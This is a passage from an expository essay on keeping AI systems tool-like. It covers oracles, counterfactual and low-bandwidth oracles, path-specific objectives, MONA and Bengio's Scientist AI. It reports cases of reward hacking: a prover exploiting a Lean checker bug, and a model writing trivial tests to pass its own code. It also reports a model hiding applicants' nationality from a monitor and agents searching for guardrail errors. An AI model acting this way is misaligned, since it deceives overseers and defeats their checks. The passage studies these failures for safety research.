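Tallinn had raised a more general form of this problem on 26 May 2011, in his emails with Karnofsky. He suggested that Karnofsky's planner must be either a narrow AI or an oracle in disguise. If it was a narrow AI, it was safe only because it was well below human level in some crucial respect, such as programming or predicting people. If it was an oracle, it seemed safe because he and Karnofsky had only considered narrow uses of it.

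A chess engine is safe because it is weak at everything except chess. A general planner seems safe when people have only asked it for driving routes, since it might display the same routes as an ordinary route planner. But it can plan other things too, and the next user could ask it how to win an election.

Karnofsky didn't accept that his planner had to be narrow. He thought even a very intelligent system might be unable to predict individual people precisely, just as people can't precisely predict an insect. He thought it might also be unable to improve on the human method of prediction, which developed over millions of years of trial and error. But manipulation doesn't require precise predictions about individuals. The route planner that displayed 33 minutes only needed the average rating for each displayed time.

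Narrow systems can still be safe under Tallinn's dilemma, since a designer may want a system that is weak in a crucial respect. But the dilemma means that a system's safety record in one domain is poor evidence of what will happen when someone widens the domain.

### A theorem prover and its faulty checker

The Math Oracle's score depends on whether its answer is correct. In practice, another program usually has to check the proof, and that program can have bugs.

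*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematics. DeepSeek trained the model partly by reinforcement learning. Lean's `apply?` command searches its library for theorems that might help with the next step. A proof that still contains this command is incomplete (*LeanTree*, 2025).

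Lean normally reports the gap. Rute (2025) wrote in the Lean community's online chat that version 4.9.0 didn't report it if the proof also contained a certain jump between types. Lean also skipped the check by its kernel, the core that verifies finished proofs. Rute didn't know whether anyone had noticed the bug before. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that at least three of the model's published proofs relied on it.

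The model may not have been trying to cheat. Rute pointed out that the step could have looked legitimate in the model's written reasoning, which he hadn't seen. *LeanTree* suggests that the smaller version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, learned the trick in training, while the version with 671 billion did not. This might explain why the smaller version did better on some problems about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. If it did learn the trick in training, it was rewarded for proofs that Lean accepted, whether or not they were valid.

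Lean's developers fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker. But *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a new proof by the smaller model that uses `apply?` when its other methods fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a different bug that made Lean mark a very short "proof" of the theorem as checked.

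The model is a language model, so it contains knowledge about much more than mathematics, but the trick didn't require that extra knowledge. A system given only axioms and Lean's commands could have found it by trial and error.

### A predictor with no concept of itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a system that could know about the whole world but would have no concept of "me". He defined such a system as one whose world model gives no special status to the system itself, its parts or its effects. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project used that supercomputer, but would never conclude that it was that project. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, treats its own actions as a special category.

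People would ask this oracle for predictions. To find a cure for cancer, they might ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. The answer might describe a scientist combining two therapies, and people would then try the combination themselves. Byrnes acknowledged that the oracle couldn't use reinforcement learning and would always need a person to act on its answers, but he thought neither drawback was as serious as it seemed.

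Suppose newspapers then report that an oracle in Mexico has found the cure, the oracle reads the reports, and someone next asks it about Alzheimer's disease. The most likely scenario may now be that scientists in Mexico consult their oracle. The system then has to predict what that oracle would tell them, and if it expects a manipulative answer, it will give one. Byrnes thought this would be a bizarre mistake, but he still recommended asking only about scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

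The oracle's safety depends partly on people asking it which events are likely, not which plan is best. Someone could ask the same system for the plan that would cure Alzheimer's fastest. It might rank "give the supercomputer in Mexico its own laboratory" first without recognising that it runs on that supercomputer, much as the city's planner could recommend a program that happened to be the planner. Removing the concept of "me" stops the system from choosing its current answer for the effect that answer will have, but the system could still find plans that use its own hardware.

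One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but thought nobody knew how to build one. A system can often predict the world better if it accounts for its own effects on it, so training for accurate predictions may produce a system that infers its own existence. Byrnes conceded that he was wrong about one of his examples, a computer that searches through all possible programs for the one that best predicts the internet. The search procedure might have no concept of itself, but the program it selects might have one. Today's language models already contain a good deal of information about themselves, although nobody designed them to be self-unaware.

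Another commenter doubted that designers could hide evidence of the oracle's effects by removing it from the data. The commenter's former employer had stripped personal details from customer records to meet a European legal standard, then found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people. Byrnes instead wanted the software to keep facts about the computation, such as "I wrote a 0 into this register", out of the world model. The oracle could then read about its effects but not connect them with anything it was doing. He considered this a computer security problem and warned that a timing bug could let such facts through.

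### A planner that barely models minds

On Arbital, a wiki where he wrote about AI safety, Yudkowsky proposed a "behaviorist" AI that would lack detailed knowledge of minds and model them only in ways its designers had approved. The name refers to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and others who avoided discussing what happens inside people's heads. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that such a system might still be able to invent nanotechnology. It would be bad at manipulating its programmers, and it wouldn't simulate people in so much detail that the simulations might suffer.

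One way to limit what an AI models is to have it detect when a problem starts to involve a mind and switch to an approved model. It would have to recognise every such case, including the many in which it models something that people have partly affected. Demand for electricity at six o'clock, for example, depends on when people get home and what they cook. Another option is to have people approve each subject before the AI studies it. But if the AI asked to study a new subject every second, they would have 86,400 requests to check each day.

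The hospital planner that assumed managers were as likely to adopt any plan as to reject it was a simple AI of this kind. It had no incentive to mislead them, but it was less useful because it couldn't predict which plans they would reject.

Kumar and Garrabrant give a reason to accept such losses in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people first check its designs on invented data. If the AI knows nothing about human judgement, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good. Similarly, they write, a high exam mark is better evidence that a student knows the subject if the student studied the subject than if the student practised on past papers.

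They also worry about programming mistakes, because a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. But they admit that removing every trace of people is hard. A transit system has to serve passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital entry, doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought that losing control at that point would suggest a deeper fault, which would probably cause trouble in some other way.

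Overseers who keep adjusting an AI until its designs look right may select misleading designs even if the AI never models a mind, as they could with Karnofsky's fixed display. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than if the AI itself optimised for approval. It could grow if training repeated the process thousands of times. A habit such as encouraging people who sound dependent relies on only a few verbal cues, so banning detailed models of minds might not prevent it.

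### A route planner that moves the traffic

An ordinary route planner can influence traffic without modelling that influence. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a city every morning, by motorway or by an old road. The motorway takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. The old road takes 30 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 cars. The planner recommends whichever road was faster yesterday and displays yesterday's time for it. Everyone follows its advice.

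| Day | Advice | Displayed time | Actual time | Time on the empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motorway | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | Old road | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | Motorway | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The travel time the planner displays is 20 minutes too short every day, and the average trip takes 45 minutes. If 750 drivers took the motorway and 250 took the old road, every trip would take 35 minutes. The planner's advice therefore wastes 10 minutes per trip on average, but the planner isn't acting as an agent. It treats traffic as independent of its advice, so it can't choose a route for the effect that recommending it would have on traffic.

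Suppose the company tests a second version that always recommends the motorway. After the first day it displays 40 minutes, and the trip takes 40 minutes. Neither version represents its effect on traffic, but the second is more accurate because its constant advice makes the traffic predictable, so the company keeps it. Like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the company has selected a program partly for its influence on drivers. A version that split the drivers between the roads could be just as accurate and save everyone five minutes, but a company that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer it.

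### The evolved radio

Selection can also find ways to use a system's physical surroundings even when the system has no world model. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes attempts to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, using ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer tried wiring patterns on a real circuit board, measured the output of each one, and bred new patterns from the most successful. Patterns scored higher if their signal was strong, steady in frequency and close to a target of 25,000 cycles per second.

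Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers, using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. These signals were stable enough over the two milliseconds of each measurement to earn a good score. To guard against interference from the British mains supply, which runs at 50 cycles per second, Layzell gave no credit for matching the target at frequencies of 60 or below, but this did not exclude radio signals from the computers.

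Other circuits relied on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Software can do something similar. A commenter on Byrnes's proposal recalled a program that won a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine ran out, although the program had no information about them.

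The circuits couldn't represent a computer or a soldering iron, and the selection process didn't either, but it tested every candidate in a room that contained them. When Bird and Layzell simulated the evolved oscillators, they included the stray electrical effects they expected in the real circuits, but the simulations failed to oscillate. They argue that a simulation can't produce a new sensor like the radio, because its programmers must decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit.

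A circuit that evolves in a simulation without radio waves can't come to depend on them. This is an advantage for someone who wants to keep a system confined, though Bird and Layzell saw it as a drawback because they wanted evolution to produce new sensors.

Byrnes argued that trial and error is much less dangerous than planning. A system without foresight can repeat a useful effect only after finding it by chance, whereas a planner can work out a long sequence of steps in advance. The radio circuits picked up signals from nearby computers, but taking control of those computers would have required many steps that earned no score on their own. This difference is a good reason to limit what a planner knows, even if doing so doesn't rule out every exploit.

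To rule out both routes, designers also have to avoid selecting systems by their effects on the real world. This is practical for chess because, as Karnofsky noted in his emails with Tallinn, programmers know all the rules, so they can simulate the game and let a program learn by trial and error. He thought that producing a general intelligence this way would require an infeasibly perfect simulation of the whole world. A predictor can instead learn from a fixed archive of text, but the protection ends if its developers retrain it on people's reactions to its answers or release whichever version users like best.

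## Staying a tool by changing what the score counts

Leaving things out of a world model can make a system less useful, as in the hospital planner example. Designers can instead let the model cover everything, including the overseers and the reward channel, and restrict what the score counts. This removes the third premise, that the score counts effects that run through them. The system can then model them fully and still choose the same output as it would if it left them out, like a route planner that ranks routes only by minutes on the road.

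Anyone can see what a score counts when a programmer has written it in one line. This is harder to see when the score depends on events that the system's own answers help to cause, so researchers draw diagrams to work it out.

### A test for incentives

A causal influence diagram shows the causal links between a decision, the score and the other variables that matter. Arrows run from causes to effects, except those pointing into the decision, which show what the system knows when it chooses.

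A system could gain by controlling a variable if the arrows in a causal diagram lead from its decision to that variable and then on to the score. Researchers call this an instrumental control incentive. If there is no such path, the system can't raise the score by changing the variable, however much it knows about it.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew these diagrams for several kinds of question-answering system. Slightly simplified, two of them look like this:

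```
Fixed labels:
    question → answer → score ← label

Outcomes after people read the answer:
    question → answer → score ← outcome
               answer → readers → outcome
```

When the labels are fixed, the score depends only on whether the answer matches the label. For example, the question might be a photograph and the label the name of the object in it. People may read the answer and act on it, but their actions don't affect the score. Everitt and colleagues note that this arrangement is sometimes called tool AI.

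In the other diagram, a path runs from the answer through the readers and the outcome to the score. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough traders trust the program, the company may go bankrupt, which would earn the program full marks.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If traders ignore the program, it can't raise its score by frightening them. The test also works only if the diagram includes every arrow. If the people who label the photographs can see the program's guesses and tend to agree with them, the labels aren't fixed, and the first diagram is wrong.

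The diagrams describe a system that optimises its score, but a finished network with frozen weights usually receives no score. Everitt and colleagues expect it to keep acting as if it did. A network that learned from fixed labels would therefore go on answering as if its answers couldn't change the facts, even after people started to rely on its answers. This is plausible but not certain, because the network could have learned a different rule that gave the same answers in training.

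### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a way to keep an oracle's answer from affecting its score through the people who read it. Their "counterfactual oracle" writes an answer, and a random device occasionally hides it before anyone can read it. When the answer is hidden, people wait for the outcome and score the oracle on how accurate the answer was. When people read the answer, the oracle gets a fixed score whatever it wrote.

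Suppose the device hides one answer in a hundred, and a newspaper asks how likely the bank is to fail. A forecast of either 0.3 or 0.99 would come true once depositors read it, but if the forecast stays hidden, the probability of failure is 0.3. Published forecasts don't affect the score, so the oracle does best by answering 0.3, even if it can work out that publishing 0.99 would start a bank run.

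With this method, only 100 out of 10,000 questions produce a score that the oracle can learn from, and people have to manage without the answers to those 100. They must also be able to check each of those answers without having acted on it. If a doctor asks which of two treatments would work better and never sees the answer, she may give neither, and nobody learns whether the oracle was right.

Each score must also depend on a single question. An oracle that maximised its total score over a year could use a published answer to persuade readers to ask easier questions, which would raise its later scores.

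In Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, an answer can still affect its own score through what people do with it, but the oracle can only pick from a short list of answers that people have written. A choice among eight answers carries three bits of information, too little for a persuasive argument or a piece of harmful code. People can act on the answer before they score it, so they can ask which of eight drugs to try on a patient.

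This oracle may still pick a bad answer if doing so raises its score, so the list shouldn't contain any disastrous ones. The limit also covers only one answer at a time. A thousand such answers carry 3,000 bits, enough for 375 letters at eight bits each, and an oracle with a long-term goal could spread a message across them, so the low-bandwidth oracle also needs a separate score for each question.

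Neither design works for questions whose outcomes take too long to observe. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking how to keep the climate healthy for the next hundred years. In a proposal called debate, two systems argue for different answers, and the one that convinces a human judge gets the reward. This produces a score immediately, but the score again depends on an overseer. Each system can gain by influencing the judge, and the only protection is that its opponent can point out the trick.

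### An answer about the wrong world

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, so anyone who does read it knows that it describes the wrong world.

Suppose the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 has a 0.3 probability of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. A counterfactual oracle answers 0.3. Depositors read this and feel slightly reassured, and the probability falls to about 0.25. The published forecast is then too high, and training won't correct the error because the score counts only forecasts that nobody reads.

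How much this matters depends on the question. Suppose a mayor asks how many people a storm will kill, and the oracle answers 40. The mayor evacuates the town and two people die. The answer didn't match the outcome, but the mayor needed it because it predicted the deaths to expect without a warning. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw her savings, however, needs to know what will happen once other depositors have read the forecast.

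### Leaving one path out of the score

A score can also count some effects of an output and leave out others. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt described a general method for this called path-specific objectives. Designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that the system shouldn't use it as a means to an end. The system then maximises only the effects on its score that don't run through that part.

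In the hospital example, the delicate part would be the managers' response. The score that rewarded a misleading description needs only one change:

```
report-score        = sum over responses r of
                      P(r | this report) × E[U | this report, r]

path-specific score = sum over responses r of
                      P(r | standard report) × E[U | this report, r]
```

Suppose managers adopt the plan in a standard report half the time. Either description of Plan A then scores 50 and Plan B scores 30, the same as when the planner had no information about the managers. The planner may now have extremely detailed information about them, but the formula doesn't use its predictions of how they would react to each report.

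This protection still has a drawback for the hospital. The planner recommends Plan A even though it could predict that the managers will probably refuse it and that truthfully recommending Plan B would save more hours on average.

Honest information and manipulation both work by changing what the reader believes. A score that excludes effects produced through those beliefs gives the system no reason to manipulate the managers, but also no reason to inform them, so something else has to keep the description accurate. The system also has no reason to avoid influencing people by accident. A news recommender whose score leaves out changes in readers' opinions won't try to cause such changes, but it may still cause them by showing the same topic every day.

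### Short horizons and foresighted approval

A system that takes many steps has more ways to affect its own score, because an early step can change how people judge a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to remove this incentive from reinforcement learning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

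```
ordinary training:  reward now + all later rewards
MONA:               reward now + overseer's approval now
```

The overseer may think far ahead and even consult forecasters or run a research project before deciding. But the approval must not depend on what happened after the action. Any long-term strategy the agent learns this way has to look sensible to the overseer in advance.

One of the three experiments concerned a language model that first writes tests for a programming task and then writes a program to pass them. The model gets a reward for writing valid tests, but nobody checks whether the tests cover the task well. Some invented numbers show what this does to the first step:

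| Tests | Reward for validity | Later reward for the program | Approval | Ordinary total | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.95 | 1.2 |
| Varied | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy, whereas MONA favours varied ones because the overseer expects them to be more useful. Even if the overseer didn't notice the trick and approved of both kinds equally, both would score the same under MONA, so training still wouldn't favour the trivial ones.

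Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using ten random seeds for each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that its program could pass them without solving the task. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

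In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to accept them. The applicant's nationality helped predict whether the loan would perform well, but a monitor checked for any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the rewritten text in a form the monitor missed, and then used it in the decision. Under MONA it did not learn to do this, because MONA does not reward the rewriting step for a better decision afterwards.

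The last experiment used a small grid in which an agent earns reward by moving blocks. The agent is meant to score with only one block, but it can obstruct a camera and then score twice. Ordinary training taught it to do this, but MONA didn't. Farquhar and colleagues also found that an overseer with noisy foresight could still teach a good policy, but that multi-step tricks could return if the approval depended on outcomes. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they give little evidence about tasks that take hundreds of steps.

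Farquhar and colleagues used a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore can't prevent flattery in a single reply, and it wouldn't help with the hospital planner, which needs only one misleading report.

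MONA also makes a system less capable. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA rules out incomprehensible strategies, whether they are good or harmful. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think those systems can still do only limited damage.

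### The Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, wants to build a very capable predictor that has no preference about what happens after it answers. In 2025 he and colleagues described a two-part design. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a given question.

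The system is meant to weigh theories by how well they fit the data and how briefly they can be written. Suppose two theories explain why a drug helps some patients. Theory A is two bits shorter than theory B, which gives it four times the starting weight. Theory B makes the trial results twice as probable. Combining these factors leaves A with a weight of 2/3 and B with 1/3. If A gives a new patient a 0.9 chance of recovery and B gives 0.3, the system reports

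```
2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7
```

A system that committed itself to the better theory would report 0.9 and be overconfident.

The design restricts two of the three pillars of agency, goals and the range of possible actions, but not intelligence. The Scientist AI can only output probabilities. Its training objective is a fixed mathematical function of a fixed set of data, so people's reactions cannot affect the score. The data and the starting weights determine the correct probability for each question, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it.

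A language model also learns from fixed text, but it learns to predict what people write. The Scientist AI treats a written sentence as an event to be explained. If a company's brochure claims that a drug is safe, one explanation is that the drug is safe, and another is that the company wants to sell it. A user can then ask for the probability that the drug is safe, rather than for a likely continuation of the brochure.

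### How agency could return

Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways such a system might still become an agent. The simplest is a badly chosen objective. If training rewarded long-term accuracy, the system could score higher by making the world more predictable. They avoid this by never letting the system's deployed answers affect its training.

Even with a good objective, a question may have more than one correct answer. One case is the self-fulfilling forecast. Another comes from the definition of conditional probability:

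```
P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)
```

If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so training can't mark any answer wrong. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system with a hidden goal could exploit this, so they want the system to refuse questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely unlikely.

The refusals limit another of their safeguards, which is to ask the system what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world. The question assumes something false, and if that assumption contradicts the system's data, the answer could be anything. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system estimate whether publishing the first copy's answer would do harm.

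The Scientist AI also has no memory where a goal could persist between questions, so the same question should always get the same answer. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from clues in the question, so Bengio and colleagues advise users not to mention the AI itself.

Their last argument is that theories with hidden goals are longer. Ten extra bits of instructions reduce a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024, and pursuing a goal would probably also make the theory's predictions less accurate. But goals might not need extra bits. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2016 that a short theory could describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve and decide to influence whoever is using the theory to make predictions. Bengio and colleagues say that this kind of threat needs more research.

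A user can also bring agency back by asking for plans. The most probable answer to "What would a successful campaign manager do next?" is a step towards winning an election. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing highly probable plans might resemble maximising a reward and carry the same dangers.

### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, is developing the design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns them probabilities. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it checks everything the generator proposes.

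LawZero plans to rewrite the data before training so that most claims have a source. "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. If a million web pages then claimed that the Earth was flat, the system would learn a lot about the people who wrote them, without necessarily inferring that the claim was true.

The most important condition for the third premise is "consequence invariance", which requires every step of the training to stay the same no matter which effects of the system's answers someone prefers. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, and also training that anticipates how accurate the system will be later.

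The estimator still has to understand that its answers affect people. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore ask it, in training, how probable an event would be if it gave each of many possible answers. In the bank example, it would estimate the probability of failure after a forecast of 0.3 and after one of 0.99. It could get both right without choosing which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical cases accurately is an open problem.

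Someone or something still has to choose which forecast to publish. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assigns this choice to a separate program called the Scaffold. It follows written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the self-consistent forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. Under that rule, it would publish 0.3 in the bank example.

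The Scaffold selects an output for its effect on readers, so it makes the third premise true again for the system as a whole. By the definition used so far, the predictor and the Scaffold together are an agent with a narrow aim. Bengio and his co-authors accept this, but they want any agency to be in code that people can read rather than in a network's weights. Heitzig suggests that his set-valued answers could replace the Scaffold's choice with a rule that ignores consequences, although he notes that his method produces a set and the Scaffold has to publish one answer.

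Consequence invariance also covers people's decisions. Developers must not choose between versions of the predictor based on how well each one did after its release. This would stop a company from keeping the route planner that made traffic more predictable. But the rule may be hard to follow, since developers normally keep the version that performs best in use. The 2026 paper allows developers to add later events to the data for a new training run, as long as they treat those events as ordinary observations.

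### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The 2026 paper proves a limit on the probability of this:

```
P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R
```

A predictor is dangerous if, even with a safety filter, using it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen threshold. If a huge number of networks with random weights were sorted into groups by how well they do on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase this share.

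Bengio and his co-authors think R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a plot succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger on 30 separate questions, and a random network has a 50% chance of making each mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about one random network in a billion makes all 30. If training can multiply this share by at most a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most about one in a million.

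The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If all 30 mistakes come from one false belief, for example that a certain chemical is harmless, a network that makes one of them will probably make the rest, and R could be close to one half. If C is a billion, the limit is about 1, so it gives no protection.

The argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. If no part of training rewards an answer for its effects, training doesn't directly select for dangerous networks, and could favour them only through an accidental correlation. Nobody has measured how strong such correlations are. Training can favour networks that search, as it did in Sokoban, and a network that searches may be able to coordinate its answers better than one that doesn't.

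Bengio and his co-authors reply that a hidden search would have to show up in the system's written explanations or make its predictions worse in a coordinated way, which training penalises. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or dangers that the data don't reveal.

These arguments can't yet be tested on a trained Scientist AI, because none exists. The experiments that LawZero lists among its research used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With a few examples, they also learned to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers sometimes use during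 training. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to detect that it is in training. If it could, that would be a reason to rely on the score rather than on the model failing to detect training. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which it will use to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) think it will take a lot of experimental work to find out whether LawZero's design fits the way companies now train AI. They add that any safety method can fail if developers won't accept the resulting loss in performance. To use LawZero's design, developers would have to give up reinforcement learning on outcomes, which is how many of them currently improve their best agents.

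### Guarding and advising an agent

Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents anyway, and they propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and a program blocks it if the probability is too high. If a safety rule is vague, the guardrail would check the action against several reasonable interpretations of the rule and block it if it probably violates one of them.

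A capable agent may learn what gets past the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. This is a good record if the agent proposes a few plans a day, but if it can try 5,000 versions of a harmful plan, about five will pass. The agent does the searching and scoring, and it can exploit the guardrail's unintentional errors. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and that more research is needed on agents that hide their goals. The 2026 proof doesn't cover deliberately misleading questions.

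A second guardrail helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Dung and Mai make this point about safety methods in general. If two guardrails each miss 10 percent of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 10 percent still get through. Two copies of the Scientist AI with the same training data would probably be closer to the second case, which weakens the proposal to have one copy check another.

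An agent could also use the Scientist AI as an adviser. It might ask for the probability of winning an election after each of a thousand possible speeches, then give the speech with the highest probability. Every answer could be honest and the predictor could have no goal for the election, but the agent would still be using it to choose a speech for its effect on voters. Tallinn's master program works the same way. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, refuse questions about how agents behave, and have another copy of the system filter out dangerous requests. These measures control who can use the predictor and for what, since consequence invariance can't prevent someone else from supplying a goal.

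In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio writes that he eventually wants to explore how to design safe AI agents on this foundation. Such an agent would need a score that counts effects on the world, and its safety would depend on what that score included and how well the guardrail predicted harm.
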